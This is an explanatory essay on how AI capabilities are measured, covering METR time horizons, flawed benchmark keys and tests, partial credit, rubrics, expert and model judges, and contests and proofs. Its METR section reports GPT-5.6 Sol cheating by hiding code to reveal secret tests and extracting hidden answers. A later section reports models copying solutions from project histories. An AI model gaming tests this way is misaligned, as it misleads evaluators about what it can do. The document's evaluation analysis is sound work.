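The research nonprofit METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

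P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where

- t is the time a human expert needs for the task;
- P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success;
- h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half;
- b is the steepness of the curve.

The time horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

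On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points give a b of about 0.585, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
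| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations from the curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate. In March, METR (2026) explained that the fit depends heavily on how well models do on very easy tasks and tends to produce a curve that is too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Part of the gap between 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes may therefore come from the choice of curve.

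A 50% horizon is useful when someone can check the result and discard the failures. For work in which one mistake could do serious harm, even an 80% success rate is far too low. The claim that a system "can do five-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without how often it succeeds.

Measured time horizons also depend on how human failures are treated. METR normally averages the times of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. But a task that takes two hours for the few who manage it is harder than one that everybody finishes in two hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler estimates that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

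Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the systems hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

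There is little data on the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, which reduced the upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

METR released another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The choice of tasks can matter as much as the fitted curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues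 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, which is messier than tasks a program can mark. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

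| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four cheat. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When the curve of success rate against task length is flat, such changes have a large effect on the horizon. At the steepness estimated for Opus 4.5, shifting the whole curve enough to raise a 50% success rate to 60% doubles the horizon.

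METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest depends on catching every cheat, and it could be too low because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figure above 270 hours is far beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR considers measurements from these tasks unreliable. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research.

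Counting cheating as failure best fits a definition of ASI, because the definition is about doing the tasks. Stealing the answer is another of Good's hollow victories. But it does take skill, and someone worried about computer security would want to count it separately. Closing the loopholes and repeating the tests would be better.

### The humans' time, money and tools

ARC Prize paid its human testers at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each tester attempted about nine games per session, so a solved game cost about $18. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. A rule that limited both sides to the human budget per game would have excluded that run. For what Astra's run cost, ARC Prize could instead have paid about 19 people to solve each game and used the best result for comparison.

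The human testers had about 20 minutes per game, with a hard limit of 30. Models could think for as long as their budget allowed, and only their actions counted. The testers earned a bonus for solving the game, however many actions they took. If they had been paid to save actions, they might have planned more carefully and set a harder baseline, but nobody told the models how they would be scored either.

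Entrants in the foundation's competition work under much tighter limits than commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives these limits as nine hours on a single graphics processor with no connection to outside services. A program that scores 30% under those limits could be a greater achievement than a commercial model that scores 40% with a large budget, but the model would be the more capable system. Some published results come from the public games instead, including those in *Schema* (2026), which tests a program-writing agent on all 25. The foundation warns that these games are considerably easier than the private ones, so a score on one set is weak evidence of how a system would do on the other.

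METR comes closer to equal conditions. The professionals it tests generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. They average about five years' experience but are new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the code could finish much sooner, so a model with a two-hour horizon may replace less than two hours of that employee's work.

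### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the system has to submit one of the five, and if it can't tell which is correct and picks at random, it still succeeds only 30% of the time. The best of five should therefore count as the system's result only if someone or something can recognise a correct attempt without already knowing the answer, as a proof checker does.

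An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and one in five wrong attempts, and the system submits the first attempt that passes.

| Attempts | Perfect check | Imperfect check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 30% |

With the imperfect check, more attempts can't raise the system's success rate much above 68%, because a wrong answer will often pass before a right one turns up. Repeated attempts are also useful only if the failures are harmless, as they are when a chemist discards bad computer models of a molecule but not when a surgeon operates on a patient.

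Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, a single attempt succeeds half the time overall. Five attempts would succeed at least once on 66% of tasks, compared with 97% if the attempts were independent, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. METR runs each task six times, but it uses the runs to estimate the success rate rather than keeping only the best one.

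Some published scores count the best of several attempts. Willison, a software developer who reviewed Astra's launch results, mentions a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what compiled programs do. A model that succeeded on 70% of independent attempts would get the same score.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game also depends on several attempts, each by a different person. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. If each person had only a 30% chance of doing so, the game would still qualify 85% of the time. Many games were easier, and six or more people solved them. But a model that gets one try at a game should be compared with one person rather than the best of ten.

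## How success is judged when people can still check the work

Harnesses, budgets and repeated attempts affect how often a system succeeds, but someone has to decide what counts as success. People can check most of the work that other people do, though checking it may take an hour or require a team of engineers. The methods in this table are ordered roughly by how much judgement marking requires, from least to most. Model judges come last because they can replace people in any of the other methods.

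| Method | What the judge has besides the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | one correct answer | right or wrong |
| Test program | code that runs the work and inspects the outcome | pass or fail |
| Partial credit | a list of checkpoints | a share of the points |
| Expert rubric or scale | written criteria and professional experience | a grade |
| Blind expert comparison | the same task done by a person | a preference |
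| Model judge | whatever a human judge would have | a grade or preference without a person |

Marking against an answer key takes almost no judgement because the people who wrote the key have already decided which answers are correct. Any mistake they made affects how every system that takes the test is marked.

### Answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes the scoring. The system submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The reasoning is not scored, so a lucky guess can earn the point, while a nearly complete solution that doesn't reach the correct answer earns none.

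Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, but in May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

Wrong keys change a score in a predictable way:

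measured score = a(1 − e) + me

Here e is the share of problems with a wrong key, a is the share of the remaining problems that the system solves, and m is the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. A perfect solver has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. In the worst case, if all 147 faulty problems had wrong keys, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

A worse solver can even outscore a perfect one. If 40% of the answers in the key are wrong, the perfect solver scores 60%. A second solver that gets only 80% of the correctly keyed problems right, but repeats the key's mistake on 60% of the others, scores 48% + 24% = 72%. This could happen if the key's mistakes are easy to make, such as forgetting a special case, or if the solver has seen the key.

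*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest from Backlist, reports that the corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the models in roughly the same order. The old scores were therefore still of some use for comparing models. They were worse evidence of how close a model was to solving every problem, because nobody could tell whether the model had failed or the answer key was wrong.

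### Test programs

There are usually many correct ways to write a program, so testers run the code to check how it behaves. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark of programming ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a real problem report that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model gets the report and the old code. Its new code has to pass tests that the model doesn't see and the old code failed, without breaking anything that used to work.

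OpenAI selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best programmer.

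- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A programmer who solves the problem with a function of another name fails.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The description mentions one of them, but the tests cover all three.
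- The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If they were impossible, an honest programmer could score at most 83.6%.

A model can get past such a limit if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the real project had introduced this parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorization, with up to 15 turns per problem. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. A score close to 100% on a test like this would therefore be stronger evidence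 of memorization than of skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

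If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound. A model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark passes 587 tasks, so at least 105 of them must be broken. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions through. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. That leaves at least 36 broken tasks that the model passed in some other way, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. It may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, much like the cheating METR found in its own tests.

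Flawed tests can therefore make a score too high as well as too low. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was much more likely to find the flaws that lower scores, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. If a test was so lax that o3 always passed it with an incomplete solution, the engineers never reviewed that problem.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects, where programmers had written each test to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for every other solution. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. That should help, but the engineers who chose the 500 problems in 2024 also looked for bad tests and missed dozens.

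### Partial credit

On a long task, pass-or-fail marking gives the same zero to a system that does nothing and one that makes a single mistake at the end. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that scores both complete and partial success. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. One task is to file an expenses claim. The system must read the company's instructions, find receipts in an email account and charges at a bank, take account of a new email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

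Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of credit earned per task, while the binary score is the percentage of tasks on which the system passes every checkpoint. The two are connected by

partial = b + (1 − b)u

where b is the binary score and u is the average credit on tasks the system didn't complete. The leaderboard site Steel.dev gives both scores for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a run by the company Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark.

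| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average credit on uncompleted tasks (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score, because GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it failed. Which model is better depends on how much partly finished work is worth. The binary score, which counts only completed tasks, can also change without the partial score. When Opus 4.7 could send several actions at a time instead of one, its binary score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%.

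A partial score of 50% doesn't mean that a system is halfway to doing the job. If each task had 27 checkpoints, and a system passed each one with the same probability, independently of the others, it would need a probability of 97.5% to complete half of its tasks. At 55%, it would complete about one task in ten million. Real systems do far better because they succeed completely on some tasks and do badly on others.

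Comparing one model's partial score with another's binary score is a serious mistake, and it is easy to make because sources report different scores. Epoch AI charts the binary score, but Steel.dev's table mostly lists partial scores, and OpenAI published only a partial score when it launched Sol. Comparing Sol's partial score of 62.7% with Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6% would make Sol look three times as good. When both are scored the same way, Sol leads by about 7 or 8 points.

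Often there is no second measurement to expose such a mistake. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

The binary score is the right one for judging whether a system can do someone's job, because an expenses claim with the wrong amount has failed even if the rest is correct. Partial credit is more useful to researchers when hardly any system finishes the task. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, for example, the models on its chart completed none of the longest tasks, those over 163 minutes. But the designers choose the checkpoints, so they also decide how much credit a system gets for an easy early step.

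Checkpoints also don't cover damage that nobody thought to check for. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes separate safety checks on some tasks to look for such side effects.

### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking work that can be good in more than one way. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), AI agents had to convert the data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format, so that a standard program could predict a mouse's behaviour from its brain activity. The agents got the papers, data and original code, and had to make many decisions about which data to keep and how to divide it up.

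All 48 initial runs produced data in the right format that the prediction program could run on, but only 11 passed every automatic check against a solution the researchers had prepared by hand. The automatic checks were also sometimes wrong. One agent divided time into intervals so long that much of the brain activity disappeared, which ruined the data for many purposes but made the predictions more accurate than those from the researchers' version. Another agent recorded a variable in seconds instead of minutes. This didn't affect the predictions or violate any instruction, but the check marked it as a mismatch.

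Zhang and Branson therefore had two people rate 1,236 individual decisions as "incorrect", "concerning", "ok", "match" or "better". A rater who reads the code can see when a high prediction score came from a bad decision. The drawback is the amount of work for experts, who must first solve every task and write the criteria, then examine how each agent reached its result.

The "better" grade matters for superintelligence because, if the top grade were "match", a system that improved on the expert's solution would get no more credit than one that reproduced it, and might even lose marks for being different. But raters can award "better" only if they recognise the improvement, and the criteria cover only what their writers thought of.

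### Good enough for a manager

Experts can also grade finished work on a general scale. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers rated how well language models did tasks from the workers' own occupations. The preliminary results include more than 17,000 ratings of over 40 models. Raters graded the work as they thought a hypothetical manager would see it, from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior quality with no edits). A 7 means the work is "minimally sufficient" without edits, and an 8 means it is of average quality.

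They fitted a curve for each standard, giving the chance of meeting it on tasks of different lengths. The log-odds of work that is at least minimally sufficient are 1.09 − 0.31 × log10(T), where T is the time a person needs for the task. The other standards have their own coefficients. The rates below assume that T is in minutes, which is consistent with the overall success rate of 60%.

| Standard | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
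|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 63% | 56% |
| Average quality or better | 52% | 45% |
| Superior quality | 28% | 24% |

The same models succeed on more than half of one-hour tasks or on about a quarter of them, depending on the quality standard. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2029, if recent progress continues, models will do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level 80% to 95% of the time. They expect comparable results at superior quality to take several more years. The quality standard is the most important part of that forecast, and a headline such as "AI will do 90% of office tasks" would leave it out.

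The highest score on the scale is still far below superintelligence. A 9 means better than an average worker, so a system could score 9 on every task without matching the best person in any occupation. The selection of tasks also favours language models, because the researchers kept only those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%.

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.31, compared with about 1.35 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original software tasks. Mertens and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of work involved. The judging may also contribute, because a person rating a week's worth of material may miss errors in the middle, while a test program runs every check however long the work is.

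### Blind comparison with a professional

A judge can assess an AI's work by comparing it with a person's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses this method for 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast, and completed each one themselves. Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and ranked the human and AI versions, which were unlabelled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

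On the 220 tasks used for the published results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. That figure counts ties as full successes. If a tenth of the comparisons had been ties, counting each as half a success would have lowered it to 42.6%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the method still applies.

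Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half agreement if only one of them called it a tie. Coin-flipping would give 50%. As with the investigator in the Strong Turing Test, the judges' mistakes limit how high a win rate can go, and the 71% makes it possible to estimate the limit. Suppose one version is always truly better and each expert picks it with probability r, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

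r² + (1 − r)²

which is 71% when r is 82%. Even a flawless system would then win only 82% of the comparisons, well short of that test's 95%. Taking a majority vote would raise the limit to 92% with three experts and 96% with five.

This calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, but some will be differences of taste. The limit also applies only to work of roughly similar quality. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Experts would presumably also agree more about a system far better than the professional, if they could see why it was better.

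Presentation influences what people prefer. Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy, yet Opus 4.1 won more often. When GPT-5 received instructions to check its layout carefully, along with some other technical help, its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

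A win rate also counts all losses the same, whether the work was a dull but correct report or a dangerous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated 23% of it as better than the professional's after all, about 48% as acceptable but weaker, and the remaining 29% as bad, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

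Patwardhan and colleagues say the method has no upper limit, because testers can replace the professional with increasingly strong models. The scale then no longer stops at human level, but the judges still have to tell two versions apart when both are better than anything they could produce themselves. GDPval is easier than a real job in one respect, because its requests specify exactly what is wanted. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the rest.

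The best judges of open-ended research may be people who have worked on the same question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two cases judged this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* AI agents took on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but this was not enough to produce research that specialists accepted, and the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, since even a system that specialists accepted half the time would have a one-in-four chance of failing both times. The original authors also have their own answer in mind, which may help them spot errors but make them less willing to accept a different approach.

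### Model judges

Expert judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval, based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 points less than the experts agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions as before, this means it picked the better version about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. It agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

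A model judge does better with narrow questions. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses one for about 12% of the total score, mainly for things a program can't easily check, such as whether an edited picture meets the requirements. The judge answers a list of yes/no questions, and the designers first tested each list on examples of correct work and plausible mistakes. Even so, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models being tested.

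Free-form answers are harder to grade. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict how scientists would solve problems that had recently been solved. A model judge graded the answers from 0 to 10 against a rubric. Its grades correlated with human grades at only r = 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If both sets of grades follow a bell curve, the model and human judges would agree on which of two answers is better about 61% of the time.

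Random errors in the grades mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, so the average could still be reliable, but a consistent bias would remain. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, grades for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while grades for agreement with what the scientists did rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A judge that overrates detail would overstate the progress between these models, however many answers it graded. Wu and colleagues also counted any grade of at least 5 as a pass, which magnified small differences. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.0 and passed 60% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.0 and passed 14%.

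Zhang and Branson tried using model judges to apply their rubric to the neuroscience tasks. Without a reference solution, the judges were only slightly better than chance at catching errors. Giving them the researchers' detailed solutions made them reliable enough to replace the human raters, and Zhang and Branson used them to evaluate newer models. This approach saves experts time on checking once an expert has done the task, but it doesn't help with a task that no expert has been able to do.

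### Passing, being preferred and being useful

Passing a test depends on what its designers thought to check, being preferred depends on the alternative and on what the judge notices, and being useful depends on what happens when people rely on the work. A contract might pass because it contains every clause on a checklist, even though most lawyers would prefer a clearer draft. The clearer draft might still be no use to a lawyer who has to check every line and could have written the contract in the time that takes.

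Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should focus less on whether AI can beat people working alone and more on how much it helps them. They cite research in which the most accurate model wasn't the best partner, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong. They also cite research in which people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. If a person can still improve a system's work, the system hasn't made people obsolete at that task, even if it beats everyone who works without it.

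Patwardhan and colleagues provide a way to estimate usefulness. An expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is

time = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs alone, and w is the share of drafts that are good enough. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times faster than the expert if nobody checked its work.

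| Share of drafts good enough | Average time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 404 minutes | no change |
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 82% | 185 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Patwardhan and colleagues use GPT-5's win rate of 39% for w, which cuts the expert's time by about 11%. But an expert in a hurry might also accept a draft that is usable though weaker than a professional's. If the ratings of GPT-5's losing work are right, accepting such drafts raises w to about 82% and more than doubles the expert's speed, even though the drafts are the same. A model whose drafts were good enough less than 28% of the time would slow the expert down, however good its successful drafts were.

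The last row shows the limit for a model that never fails, if the expert spends 109 minutes on each review. Skipping the reviews would make the work much faster, but nobody would catch the occasional wrong diagnosis.

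## Recognising superhuman work through contests, outcomes and proofs

Because judges make mistakes, a measured win rate can differ from how often a system's work is really better. Suppose a system's work is truly better than a human's in a share q of comparisons, and the judge picks the better version with probability a. The system wins a comparison if its work is better and the judge notices, which has probability qa. It also wins if its work is worse and the judge makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − a). The observed win rate is therefore

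w = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

| True share of better work (q) | Win rate if the judge is right 90% of the time | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 73% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The bottom row shows a perfect system's win rate. Even with the most accurate of these judges, that rate is below the Strong Turing Test's 95% threshold. With a judge who can only guess, every system scores 50%.

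A tester who knew the judge's accuracy could correct for it by rearranging the formula:

q = (w + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

A measured win rate of 88% means that the system's work was better 97.5% of the time if the judge is 90% accurate, but only 92% if the judge is 95% accurate. The first figure is above the threshold and the second is below it. To measure the judge's accuracy, the tester needs comparisons where the better answer is already known, and these are scarce when the work is beyond what any expert can produce.

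Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. The majority of three judges is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2% for a = 0.9

But judges with similar training often make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is still right 90% of the time, but they all share half of their mistakes. Then every judge is wrong on the same 5% of comparisons. A panel of three is right 94.2% of the time, and a larger panel cannot exceed 95%. If the judges share all their mistakes, a panel of any size is right 90% of the time, the same as a single judge. A fluent falsehood like those that participants in the persuasion study failed to notice could easily fool everyone on a panel.

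In some fields, the rules of a game, later events or a proof checker determine which work is better, so nobody has to decide.

### Games

A beginner who knows how the chess pieces move can confirm a checkmate almost without error, even when both players are far stronger than the beginner. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. A panel comparing individual moves might well have preferred a more ordinary one, but AlphaGo won the game.

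Magnus Carlsen's highest official chess rating was 2,882, in 2014. Lists that rate chess programs put the strongest at around 3,600. A gap of about 720 points gives the program an expected score of about 98% against him. The comparison is loose because these programs play one another and hardly ever play people.

A game program can also be measured far above the human range, because stronger programs can serve as opponents when people are no longer a challenge. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A hundred straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 96.3%, or a gap of about 566 Elo points. DeepMind estimated the gap at more than 1,400 points by also using games against programs of intermediate strength, which lost to AlphaGo Zero less often.

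Such chains assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. In 2023, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program usually beat KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position, though it didn't play Go well in general. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games. KataGo would therefore have failed a test that let a sceptic choose the human opponent, even though it would have beaten nearly every professional at the time.

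Contests can identify superhuman work only where rules settle who won and an opponent is trying to win, which excludes tasks such as designing a hospital. A tester could turn hospital management into a scored simulation, but a high score would show skill at the simulation, and the simulation's designers would have decided what counts as a good hospital.

### Forecasts

A forecaster gives an event a probability, and later the event either happens or doesn't. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

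(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25.

In 2026, an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments in which people forecast the same events on the website Metaculus. Good formatting or persuasive writing can't explain such a win, but luck can, at least in part. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 50% chance, and one forecaster always says 50% while a rival is always 10 percentage points off. On average, the rival's score is worse by only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

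| Independent questions | Chance that the worse forecaster finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 2% |

If the rival were only 5 points off, it would take 1,600 questions to separate the two this clearly. Questions also tend to depend on one another. Ten questions about the same war may all depend on the outcome of one battle, so they provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. In a large field, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky, so finishing near the top in several tournaments would be better evidence of superhuman forecasting than winning once.

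A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, as a recent surprise in mathematics shows. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. In November, a mathematician announced a computer-checked proof of one, the Riemann Hypothesis. If it counts, the forecast scores 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. But events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such surprise doesn't make them bad forecasters.

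When judging forecasts, delay is a harder problem to overcome than luck. Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until 2036, and by then the system that made it will probably be obsolete. Testing the system on past events would be quicker, but its training data may describe them. Evaluators can more practically use questions that resolve within months, but they then have to assume that the same skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, which may not be true.

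### What a proof checker establishes

A proof can be checked without waiting for events. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Even someone who couldn't have found or understood the proof can run the check. In February 2026, OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* that it was hard to establish whether research-level proofs were correct without expert review. By August, the company was releasing a Lean certificate with each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

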